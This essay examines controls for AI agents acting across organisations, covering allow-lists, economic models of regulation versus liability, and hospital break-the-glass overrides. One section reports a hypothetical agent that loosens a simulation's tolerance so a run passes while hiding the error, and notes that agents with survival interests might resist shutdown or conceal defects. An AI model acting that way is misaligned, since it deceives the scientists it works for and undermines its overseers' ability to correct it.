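# Prevention and accountability as combined defences for AI agents that act across organisations

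## Why a list of permitted actions runs out at an organisation's edge

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out each step with little or no human input. Its tools may let it search the web, query a database, send messages or make payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two other roles matter when something goes wrong: the developer, who trained the model or built the agent, and the deployer, who puts it to use. A company that buys an agent and sets it to work on its own orders is both deployer and principal.

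Agents have begun to act on systems that their principals do not own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents from Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and others from HappyRobot that negotiate carriers' rates for freight operators such as DHL. The other side of these deals is still mostly human. Every such deal crosses a trust boundary, the line where one party's authority over systems, rules and records ends and another's begins. A supplier's ordering portal is outside the buyer's boundary even if both firms rent machines in the same data centre.

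Prevention is any measure that stops a harmful action before it takes effect, such as a permission check or an approval step. Accountability covers the arrangements for tracing an action, after it has taken effect, to a responsible party, who must then explain it, repair the damage, pay or accept a sanction.

### Default denial and its strength

The simplest preventive measure is an allow-list, which sets out in advance the actions, tools or destinations an agent may use. Software refuses everything else. This approach, called default denial, goes back at least to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for secure computers. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give their version as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*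 illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may leave through only in an emergency. A companion principle, least privilege, grants a program only the powers it needs for its job.

An allow-list is strong because it needs no judgement at run time. The software compares each requested action with the list and gives the same answer however persuasive the message behind the request. If a fraudster tricks the agent into trying to pay an account that is not on the list, the payment fails. An auditor can read the whole list in an afternoon. Omissions are also safer than in a list of forbidden actions, because a missing entry causes a refusal that somebody notices instead of letting a harmful action through. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions one at a time, credits fixed rules with being fast, cheap and auditable, but argues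 that they have a structural limit that writing more rules cannot remove.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". Under this older definition, the entity that holds a permission also answers for its use, but when an AI agent holds the permission, a company or person has to answer for how the agent uses it.

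### A replacement motor

Suppose a motor fails on a food company's packing line. Under its allow-list, the company's purchasing agent may read stock records and engineering drawings, request quotes from six approved suppliers, order from them up to €5,000 at a time, book one carrier, and instruct the bank to pay accounts that the company has registered. This is usually enough, but this time none of the six suppliers has a replacement. A web search finds a distributor abroad with one in stock. To get the line running, the purchasing agent must agree a price with the distributor's own sales agent, arrange transport from a warehouse that the usual carrier does not serve, and have the bank pay an account that nobody at the company has seen before.

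Under the list, the task stops at the first message to the distributor. Nobody could have entered the distributor's name in advance, because it came from the search. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their project starts with agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it does not yet cover the distributor's sales agent. Adding the distributor by hand would also mean deciding whether to trust it. Reid and colleagues observe that in open environments, where no shared authority vouches for strangers, a company cannot establish a counterparty's incentives, capability or behaviour beforehand.

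Suppose a buyer adds the distributor anyway. The sales agent replies with a link to an online tool for checking that the motor fits, but the tool is not on the list. The new carrier has just replaced its booking interface. The bank has introduced an extra check on first payments to foreign accounts. These firms can change their systems or rules without the food company's consent, and each change can make a previously correct entry block legitimate work.

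An entry that still matches after a change is worse than one that stops matching. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that when an operator changes a tool's description, the agent can gain new actions without anyone deploying new code. Meanings can also differ when the interface stays the same. Reid and colleagues give the example of two firms that share a data field called "deadline" or "authorised" but attach different operational meanings to it. If the distributor's "delivery Friday" means the day the motor leaves the warehouse, the packing line will stand idle over the weekend even though both agents followed the format.

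Delegation, passing authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another, also goes out of date. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant 10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. An administrator could have reversed an internal transaction, but here an outside seller holds a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

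### What an entry cannot express

Even if the food company's list included every supplier, carrier and account it will ever need, it would still miss much of what separates a good action from a bad one. Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited permissions called scopes. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content.

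Finer rules solve some of this problem. A policy is a rule, checked by software, that decides from an action's type, arguments and context whether it may proceed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that restrict payments to approved merchants and cap the amount of each one. It separates objective rules, which software can verify ("never send money to account 183509"), from subjective ones, which need interpretation ("never send money to people I don't like"). Rules about a payment's purpose tend to be subjective. A €4,000 payment to the distributor is right if it buys the motor but wrong if the sales agent has talked the purchasing agent into a maintenance contract that nobody wanted, and the payment instruction may look identical in both cases. Telling them apart takes judgement at run time, which the allow-list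 was meant to avoid.

Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. The purchasing agent may read engineering drawings, since it needs them to identify the motor, and it may write to the distributor. With both permissions, it can send the distributor the layout of the production line. Similarly, it can get round a €5,000 limit by placing two orders of €4,900. Surapani and colleagues examine the threat of an agent combining permitted reading with a tool that transmits data, and they name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms. Checking combinations in advance soon becomes impractical. Forty permitted actions make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, even without counting the order of the steps or the data that pass between them.

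### Small gaps over a long task

Even a list with very few gaps will interrupt most long tasks. If the list covers any given step with probability *c*, and steps are independent, a task of *n* steps finishes without an exception with probability *c*ⁿ. For *c* = 0.98 and *n* = 50, this is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364, so about 64% of tasks include at least one action that the list does not cover. For 95% of 50-step tasks to finish without an exception, the list would have to cover each step with a probability of about 0.999.

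The 0.98 is illustrative, and the independence assumption is doubtful because real gaps cluster. One unknown supplier can account for a dozen uncovered steps. For the same average coverage, clustering means that more tasks run without an exception and the rest have several each. In the extreme case, where the list covers either a whole task or none of it, 98% of tasks would finish.

The location of the gaps matters as much as their number. Suppose that 40 of the 50 steps are inside the company and the list covers all of them, while each of the 10 outside steps has a 0.9 chance of coverage. The average is still 0.98, but the chance that the list covers every step is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Every exception now occurs at the trust boundary, so more work on the internal entries would not raise that chance.

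### Wildcards, locked-down agents and membership rules

A wildcard is an entry that matches anything of a kind, such as any supplier, web address or account. One wildcard would have let the motor through, but it would also have removed the list's protection, which came from refusing destinations that nobody had examined. "Pay any account up to €5,000" limits the size of each loss but not who receives the money, so a forged invoice for €4,900 goes through.

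People still tend to broaden the entries on a list into wildcards over time. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* explains that too little access stops people from working and is noticed immediately, whereas too much goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack. It mentions a large company where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password. The person who maintains the purchasing agent's list will hear about every blocked order the same day, but may hear nothing for years about an entry that is too broad.

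A company can instead accept the gaps and keep the agent's job small. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations mostly gave their outward-facing agents narrow tasks with strict guardrails, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. An allow-list may well be sufficient for work like that, but it makes the agent less flexible. In the food company's case, a restricted agent would report that no approved supplier has the motor, and a human buyer would take over. Assessors often refuse to approve a broader agent for deployment, because conventional risk assessment requires a complete list of a system's activities and those of a broad agent are "by construction, not enumerable".

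Marketplaces offer something in between. If the food company and the distributor both belong to a trading platform with common terms, the list's author can write "any member" and cover firms they have never heard of. This is still formally a wildcard, but it differs from "any account" because the platform knows who its members are, settles disputes between them and can expel them, so members have something to lose.

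### Value, locks and punishment

Lampson builds his account of security on that difference. Houses are easy to break into and credit cards easy to forge, yet most people live with weak defences. Security in the real world, he argues, rests on value, locks and punishment. A thief weighs the value of the gain against the risk of punishment, which is the cost of the punishment times the probability of receiving it. Write *G* for the gain, *F* for the cost of the punishment to the offender and *p* for the probability. Deterrence then holds when

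*G* < *p* × *F*.

A fraudulent distributor might stand to gain €4,000 by selling a motor that does not exist, and face a €20,000 penalty if caught. With a 30% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is €6,000, which is more than the gain, so the fraud is unprofitable. It becomes profitable if the chance drops to 10%, because the expected penalty is then only €2,000.

Locks prevent casual intrusion by making break-ins harder, but they do not provide absolute security. Lampson's example of a near-perfect defence is the bank's safe deposit box, which is so expensive and inconvenient that people keep in it only what they seldom need and could hardly replace. For everything else, they compare the cost of protection with the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability, and often sensibly accept the risk. Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering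 from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

That ranking depends on conditions, some of which Lampson states. He notes that in national security the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish attackers, so avoiding mistakes matters more. The same reasoning applies to any harm that nobody can undo. The bank may recover a payment for a missing motor, but once the distributor has read the engineering drawings, no later sanction can make them secret again.

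The condition also fails when *p* approaches zero. Lampson (2005), in *Accountability and Freedom*, says that this happened on the Internet, where victims cannot find the offenders, so there is no accountability and no penalty is large enough to compensate. Agents make the search harder. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is transient and that dismissal or liability cannot deter it. A sanction has to reach a person or a company. This requires attribution, which means establishing which agent performed an action and which principal answers for it. Finding the principal may still not be enough, because a judgment-proof offender (one that cannot pay for the harm it causes) faces a penalty only as large as its assets. If the fraudulent distributor is a shell company with €2,000 in the bank, even certain punishment costs it less than the €4,000 it gained.

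Another limit is that deterrence depends on the wrongdoer weighing the penalty, as Lampson's thief does. When a purchasing agent misreads "delivery Friday", it makes a mistake without weighing anything, so a penalty can work only through the people who chose, configured and supervised the agent. Economists analyse this effect in formal models of liability.

Lampson's remedy for the Internet needs no central authority. Each user can choose to accept input only from accountable parties, by which he means those who can be punished, whether by a fine, dismissal, ostracism or prison. He concedes that this shuts out much of what people enjoy online, so he proposes a locked-down computer for important work, which demands accountability from all its inputs, and a second, unrestricted one that the owner wipes whenever it becomes corrupted. For the purchasing agent, the company could list conditions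 instead of supplier names. It could require, for instance, that a supplier has proved its identity or put money in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it and releases it only when stated terms are met. The distributor abroad might meet such a condition even though nobody at the company had heard of it that morning.

Such a condition is only as reliable as the proof of identity or the deposit behind it, and some actions will still match no entry on the list. The company can let the refusal stand and leave the packing line idle, or ask a buyer to approve each exception, which takes time and attention. Or it can let the agent proceed and examine the record afterwards, much as hospitals do when a doctor opens a patient's file in an emergency. Payment networks, courts and insurers have also had to decide what should happen to actions that a list does not cover.

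## An economic model of rules in advance and liability afterwards

Economists studied the choice between rules in advance and payment afterwards long before AI agents existed, using examples such as new drugs and toxic waste. They use "regulation" to mean a minimum standard that a party must meet before it may carry on an activity. Liability makes the party pay for harm after it happens. They call the party whose activity may cause harm the "injurer", even if no harm occurs.

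In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell names four considerations that decide whether rules in advance or liability afterwards serves society better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about care to the injurer, which is sensible if the injurer knows most about the danger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the working version of a second 1984 article, gives the example of a man felling a tree in his backyard. No authority could know how likely the tree is to hit his neighbour's garage. But a health regulator may understand a chemical's dangers better than the firms that use it. The case for regulation is also stronger where a firm could not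 pay for the damage, as when a dam collapses, and where victims cannot tell who harmed them. For example, a patient's lung cancer may come from the workplace, X-rays or natural causes.

Liability tends to cost less to run than rules set in advance, because courts act only after harm while inspectors have to check everyone. Shavell illustrates this with an accident probability of about 0.0003 and an administrative cost of $200 per accident, or six cents per injurer. (The working paper prints 18 cents, apparently a slip.) Few inspections cost so little, though he adds that random checks would narrow the gap. Shavell (2012) argues that this saving also lets courts examine conduct in more detail than regulators do.

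For AI agents, some of the four considerations favour rules in advance and others favour liability afterwards. The food company knows far better than any regulator what the wrong motor would do to its packing line. But a shell company cannot pay for a fraud, and if nobody can trace an agent, its principal cannot be sued. Approving every exception takes up a buyer's time on each order, while a dispute does so only when an order goes wrong. Accountability still requires some work in advance, because the company must keep records of harmless actions too, since nobody knows beforehand which ones a court will ask about.

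### The model

An injurer spends an amount *x* on care. For a company with an agent, this would include testing, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what the agent can reach), approval steps and supervision. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, but each extra euro reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, which differs between injurers. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

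*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Care is at its ideal level when one more euro of it would reduce expected harm by exactly one euro.

Under liability, the injurer minimises something else:

*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the chance that a victim successfully holds the injurer liable, and *y* is the injurer's assets. An injurer found liable pays min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the harm and its assets, because nobody can collect more than it owns. The formula is the same as society's, except that *q* · min(*h*, *y*) replaces *h*. An injurer therefore takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or its assets are below the harm.

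*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, treats a proportional reduction in liability and a cap on liability as separate failures. Courts could in principle correct the reduction by multiplying the award by 1/*q*, so that an injurer who pays only half the time pays double. A larger award doesn't remove the cap, which also limits the penalty in Lampson's deterrence condition.

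The regulator in Shavell's model knows how harm varies across injurers but not how much harm each one could cause. It has to set one standard *s* for all of them, and its best option is to require the level of care that is ideal for the average harm. Low-risk injurers then take too much care and high-risk injurers too little. Someone writing an allow-list faces a similar difficulty, because they have to write the entries before seeing the cases.

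When both systems operate, each injurer takes the care that regulation requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. Shavell proves that the best standard is lower with liability than without it, provided that liability is not too weak. Under regulation alone, lowering the standard would reduce everyone's care. When liability also applies, high-risk injurers already take more care than the standard requires, so lowering it affects only low-risk injurers, for whom it was too strict.

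In his numerical example, harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. If injurers have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and it binds only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, and liability adds nothing.

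### A worked example

In this constructed example, all amounts are in thousands of euros. Let *p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *x*). Half of the injurers, such as companies whose purchasing agents buy office supplies, would cause harm of 25. The other half, such as companies whose agents buy parts for machines that can wreck a production line, would cause harm of 225.

Setting the marginal benefit of care equal to its marginal cost gives *h*/(1 + *x*)² = 1, so ideal care is √*h* − 1. That is 4 for the low-risk companies and 14 for the high-risk ones. Their total costs are 4 + 25/5 = 9 and 14 + 225/15 = 29, an average of 19.

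If *q* = 0.64 and every company has ample assets, care under liability alone is √(0.64*h*) − 1, which is 3 for the office-supply buyers and 11 for the machine-part buyers. The average cost rises slightly to 19.5. A single standard does worse. Average harm is 125, so the best standard is √125 − 1, about 10.2, and the average cost is 21.36. That standard makes the office-supply buyers spend two and a half times what they should, while the machine-part buyers still spend too little.

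Liability combined with a standard of only 4 brings the average down to 19.375. The standard raises the low-risk companies from 3 to 4, and liability keeps the high-risk ones at 11. With only two types of company, the best joint standard equals the ideal for the low-risk type. In Shavell's model, where harm varies continuously, the best joint standard is somewhat above the ideal for the least risky party.

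If every company's assets fall to 25, a machine-part buyer has no more to lose than an office-supply buyer, so both spend 3. The average cost under liability alone rises to 34.25, nearly all of it from the high-risk group. The best standard is again about 10.2, with or without liability, and liability adds nothing to it.

| Arrangement | Care if *h* = 25 | Care if *h* = 225 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
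| Ideal | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| Liability alone, ample assets | 3 | 11 | 19.5 |
| Best single standard alone | 10.2 | 10.2 | 21.36 |
| Liability and a standard of 4, ample assets | 4 | 11 | 19.375 |
| Liability alone, assets of 25 | 3 | 3 | 34.25 |
| Liability and the best standard, assets of 25 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 21.36 |

The joint arrangement improves on liability alone by only 0.125. Most of its gain over the single standard comes from being able to relax that standard, and how far it can be relaxed depends on *q*, the chance of holding an injurer liable. With ample assets, a standard of 4 remains best as long as *q* is above about 0.33. Below that, the best standard jumps to 10.2. Better attribution of agents' actions can therefore be worth its cost because it allows looser rules, even if the number of lawsuits never changes.

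All of this assumes that companies know their own risk. Shavell also considers harm with two parts. Only the injurer knows the first part, and only the regulator knows the second, which is common to all injurers. An agent's deployer may well be in this position. It knows what its own orders are worth but may not know about a flaw in the underlying model that affects every company using it. In his example, the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and the best joint standards are $0, $70 and $81 respectively. When the regulator knows that the danger is greater than injurers think, it should set a higher standard.

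### Injurers who cannot pay

The case with assets of 25 is the judgment-proof problem, which *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses in more detail. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. This reduces the care it takes and also distorts its earlier decision about whether to carry on the activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility has only a hundred million to lose.

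A safety standard corrects how much care a company takes, but not its decision whether to use an agent at all. In the constructed example, a machine-part buyer with assets of 25 that meets the standard of 10.2 expects to pay about 11.6, including its liability, while the full cost to society is about 30.3. If using the agent is worth 20 to the company, it will go ahead, even though society as a whole would be better off if it did not.

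Compulsory insurance can correct both, since the premium makes the company pay for expected harm in advance. Few judgment-proof injurers would buy full cover voluntarily. For the injurer with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go towards losses it would never have paid. A fully insured injurer takes ideal care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the injurer in Shavell's model takes no care at all, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its own assets at risk. An insurer of AI agents would need to know how a company actually supervises them, which is harder to verify than whether it has installed a particular control.

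Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, or collateral posted in advance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this can keep out parties who ought to take part. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily afford the expected losses. Small firms with useful agents might face the same barrier.

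### What a court will count as careful

The model so far has assumed strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below the level the court considers due. This gives it a stronger incentive to take care, because reaching that level removes its liability. In the constructed example, a high-risk company would spend the ideal 14 under a negligence rule as long as its assets exceeded about 88, even though it could cause harm of 225. If companies had ample assets, a negligence rule alone would achieve the ideal average of 19, and no standard could improve on it.

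For that to work, the company has to know what the court will demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) drops this assumption. In its model, the company learns the legal standard only from the court's judgment after an accident. A company already taking ideal care then has two opposing incentives. It could save money by taking less care, because it might still win in court. But taking a little more care would reduce its chance of having to pay for the whole loss.

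Which force is stronger depends on how precisely the firm knows the standard of care. If it has only a vague idea, a small increase in care hardly changes its chance of winning a lawsuit, so it tends to take too little care. If it knows the standard almost exactly, a little extra care protects it well from lawsuits, so it tends to take too much. The 1987 working version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen cites genetic engineering as a case of great uncertainty and car accidents as a case of little. Companies that deploy AI agents are probably closer to the genetic engineering case. A minimum standard set in advance can then raise their care, and as in Shavell's model, it should be lower than if it were used without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment of the same title, regarded the argument as a conjecture and completed it by adding one mild assumption.

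The two models thus support, for different reasons, a low standard backed by liability. Shavell's model depends on the possibility that injurers may escape suit or run out of money. The Kolstad model would hold even if every victim sued and every firm could pay, as long as firms could not predict how courts would rule.

### A penalty the agent does not feel

When the injurer uses an AI agent, the party that pays is no longer the one choosing each action. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues against relying on liability mainly for this reason. It describes an agent at a computing centre that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this would hide the error that the scientists needed to see. A human who did this would know that it might end their career,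 whereas the agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but this repairs a product and does not deter anyone. Even an agent that can predict the consequences will not be deterred if its objective still favours finishing the run.

DeBardeleben thinks that giving agents something to lose might backfire, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

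DeBardeleben considers the obvious reply that the law does not try to deter an autopilot or a medical device, but holds its makers and users responsible. In Shavell's model, too, *x* is the organisation's choice. The company decides whether to use an agent, what authority to give it and who reviews its work, and these decisions affect *p*(*x*) without the agent having to fear anything. DeBardeleben accepts this reply as "partly right", but insists that liability only determines who pays unless it leads to preventive controls before the agent acts.

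The reply holds within the model, but agents may make care more expensive. An employee who fears dismissal takes care without the employer paying extra for it, and a company that replaces the employee with an agent has to pay for a substitute. Suppose the change doubles the probability of an accident at each relevant level of spending. Ideal care for the high-risk company in the constructed example then rises from 14 to about 20, and its actual spending under liability alone rises from 11 to about 16. The penalty still works by influencing the budget that managers set before the agent starts.

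Holding a deployer liable works only as well as its managers can control the agent. Shavell applies the same condition to holding firms liable for their employees. Extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that this party has assets at stake and can influence the injurer's conduct. A deployer that can restrict an agent's tools but cannot inspect or retrain the model controls only part of the risk, and the developer controls much of the rest.

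### Harm beyond repair and beyond any firm's assets

Some harm is permanent, such as the disclosure of the food company's engineering drawings. Liability can still deter such harm, because an injurer's care depends on what it expects to pay, not on whether the payment fully compensates the victim. But courts may award too little for losses that money cannot replace. If a court awarded 100 for a harm of 225, the high-risk company with ample assets would reduce its care from 11 to 7, and its total cost to society would rise from 29.75 to about 35.1. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines such partial compensation, for instance after a death or serious injury, and finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient and that combining it with regulation may be best.

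Harm larger than any firm's assets is a harder case, because a firm's liability stops rising with the harm once it reaches the firm's assets. If a company has assets of 400 and its agent could cause harm of 10,000, ideal care is 99, at a total cost of 199. With *q* = 0.64, liability induces care of only 15 and the total cost is 640, of which the company expects to bear 31. The company would spend no more on care if the possible harm doubled. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, since the threat of prison can influence managers who have no more money to lose, but these penalties are costly to impose and still depend on catching someone.

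Nearly all the protection here has to come from prevention, and a regulator must know enough to demand care of 99 when the company would choose 15. Even then, if letting the agent act is worth less than 199, no level of care makes it worthwhile, and the right rule is to refuse the action.

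## Hospital records: emergency access with later review

Refusing an action can do harm too. If a hospital's software blocks a doctor from opening an unconscious patient's record, the doctor may give a drug the patient is allergic to. Many hospitals therefore let clinicians override a refusal if they give a reason and the system logs what they open. This is usually called "break the glass", a name that *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* traces to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

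Most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling, deny access when in doubt. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, explains that health care reverses this default. The reason is easy to put in symbols. Let *r* be the probability that a request is legitimate, *B* the harm of refusing a legitimate one and *H* the harm of granting an improper one. Granting the request is better when

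*rB* > (1 − *r*)*H*.

If 95% of requests for emergency access are legitimate, the hospital should grant them unless improper access does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Improper access is rarely that much more harmful when the patient's life is at risk.

Hospitals need overrides because nobody has managed to write a complete set of access rules. Evered and Bögeholz (2004), in *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, tried to give each user of one small system only the access they needed, and found the resulting constraints too complex to express clearly in static lists. Røstad, in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), attributes the difficulty to the fact that care is often unpredictable. A diagnosis may change several times, and each change can bring in a department that had no earlier connection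 with the patient. Rules that don't keep up with these changes get in the way of work. In a survey by Andresen and Aasland that Hystad cites, 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers said that missing access had kept them from doing a task.

### From refusal to sanction

Hystad describes how access works in DIPS, the record system of Norway's largest supplier. When a clinician tries to open a record, the software checks for a current link between the patient and the clinician's unit, such as an admission, a referral or a planned appointment. If there is none, it blocks access, and the clinician can choose between two overrides.

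Staff call the first type of access "green light". It is for legitimate work that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. The clinician picks a reason from a list, for example a question from the patient's relatives, and may add a comment. Access lasts one day unless the clinician changes the period. The second type, "blue light", is for emergencies. It opens nearly all the patient's medical data, and the clinician must write the reason in their own words. Some other systems also make the clinician retype a password and unlock the record part by part.

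DIPS keeps a separate log for each override. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how a hospital can also have the system alert someone immediately by email, text message or phone call, so that this person or another can investigate whether the clinician had a good reason. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires hospitals to follow up every emergency override as a nonconformity, which is a departure from the rules that somebody must look into. Patients can also see which hospital employees have opened their record, through *Patient records* on the national portal Helsenorge, and may recognise a name, such as a neighbour's, that an auditor would not.

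A clinician who cannot justify the access may face a reprimand, lose the right to override or receive a heavier penalty. The hospital has its own reasons to pursue the matter. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018), a study of a large Dutch hospital, points out that misuse can have legal and financial consequences for the hospital.

### Allowing what can be undone

In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) generalised this approach as optimistic access control. He divides actions into legitimate ones, which the system explicitly allows; dangerous ones, which it explicitly forbids; and questionable ones, which may be legitimate but need powers the user does not normally have. In his example of a questionable action, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, and cannot reach an administrator.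 An ordinary system would stop the employee from editing the configuration file, but an optimistic one allows the edit and the administrator decides later whether it was reasonable.

This works only if most users behave properly, rarely need to take questionable actions, and cause only damage that an administrator can repair. To meet the last condition, Povey's rules require every procedure that a user may run in this way to have a second procedure, certified beforehand, that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also authenticate the user and keep an append-only log, whose existing entries nobody can alter, with enough detail to reconstruct and reverse each action. Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that could restore files after a change.

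Under these rules the administrator still writes a list in advance, but of actions that someone can reverse. This is easier than listing everything users will need, because it depends on the system rather than on future events.

Povey suggests health care as a suitable setting and accounting as a poor one, the latter because of the risk of fraud. His argument holds for changes to a record, such as a wrong entry in a medication list, but not for reading one. If a nurse looks up a neighbour's psychiatric history, no second procedure can undo what the nurse has learned. Break-the-glass access is mainly a way to read records, so a hospital that adopts it has to depend on review and sanctions rather than reversal.

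### Having to prove it afterwards

*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes what such a review could require. In the paper, an "agent" is any party that handles data, whether a person or a program. The system always grants access when an agent requests it, but an auditing authority may later require the agent to prove that a policy permitted the action.

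A log entry in this system has three parts: the action, the conditions that held at the time, and the obligations that the agent met or promised to meet. In one of their examples, a policy lets people aged 21 or over drink alcohol if they pay ten dollars. Alice's entry records that she drank a beer, that she was old enough and the beer was alcoholic, and that she paid. In an audit she has to derive her permission from the policy and these facts, and a program can check every step of the derivation. For a hospital, a simple policy might read

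treats(*d*, *p*) ∧ emergency(*p*) → read(*d*, record of *p*),

where *d* is a doctor and *p* a patient. A doctor who opened the record would have to show that both conditions held at the time.

Agents can choose whether to log an action, but they have good reason to log it. An emergency at four o'clock is over by the time of the audit, and an agent that didn't log it can no longer use it in a proof. The action may also come to light without a log if another party observed it and reports it. If an agent checks that it could prove its permission before it acts, and then logs the conditions, it will pass any audit. Accountability here works partly by making agents do their own preventive checks.

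The logic also handles delegation. If Alice tells Bob that he may print a document, Bob can cite her permission, and Alice must then show that she was entitled to give it. An auditor can follow this chain of permissions from one agent to the next.

Cederquist and colleagues assume that a trustworthy source has certified the conditions recorded in the log, as when someone checks a driving licence. The reasons in a hospital's override log usually have no such certification. If a clinician picks "question from a relative", the auditor must check separately whether a relative called.

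### Overrides as routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. They concluded that staff used the exceptions to normal access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff recorded were standard phrases or uninformative.

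Hystad gives figures from Røstad's log analysis, which covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The general override accounted for 17% of all look-ups and the emergency override for 0.07%. Hystad also gives counts of 54,096 and 67, respectively, but these cannot both be look-ups, because they would imply different totals, about 318,000 and 96,000. They would make sense as counts of patients' records, in which case staff used the general override on more than half of the records they opened that month.

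Most of the reasons that could be understood were ordinary. Røstad recommended adding six standard reasons to the list, including referrals, outpatient visits, and patients who were on the ward but wrongly registered in the computer. Administrators can thus use an override log to find missing rules. Norwegian hospitals have since moved towards "decision-based" access, which opens a record to the people carrying out a decision about the patient's care. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, found that checking even a few percent of a large hospital's overrides was a very big job under the older role-based rules. It suggested that decision-based access would probably help.

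Sørlandet hospital trust made the change in October 2012. Hystad obtained its logs for August and September 2013, when staff used overrides 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day. Only 180 of these were emergencies. The most common reason, recorded 10,031 times, was internal control and quality assurance. Secretaries made roughly 11,700 overrides, more than a third of the total, and senior doctors made about 3,400. Without figures from before the change, nobody can tell whether it reduced the number of overrides, but it clearly left too many to review. At five minutes each, the 180 emergencies would take 15 hours to check, but all the overrides would take about 2,800 hours, or the full-time work of some nine people over the two months.

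Frequent overrides also weaken the access rules they were meant to supplement. Staff at Sørlandet found overrides tiresome, and the trust responded partly by giving wider ordinary access than it had planned. Wider access means fewer logged overrides, but it doesn't make any patient's record more private. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where overrides made up about 15% of opened documents, a third of the staff who used them most did not consciously choose a reason from the list.

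Software can search the logs for suspicious patterns instead. A pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012 produced 17 such patterns and tested eight of them on about 7.3 million look-ups. It gave 150 look-ups a particularly high score, and managers followed up on 29 of them. This is a manageable number, but it gives little indication of how much snooping the pilot missed. In the survey by Andresen and Aasland, 17.6% of respondents admitted to having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. In a later survey of 264 staff at the Oslo hospital, the figure was 13.6%.

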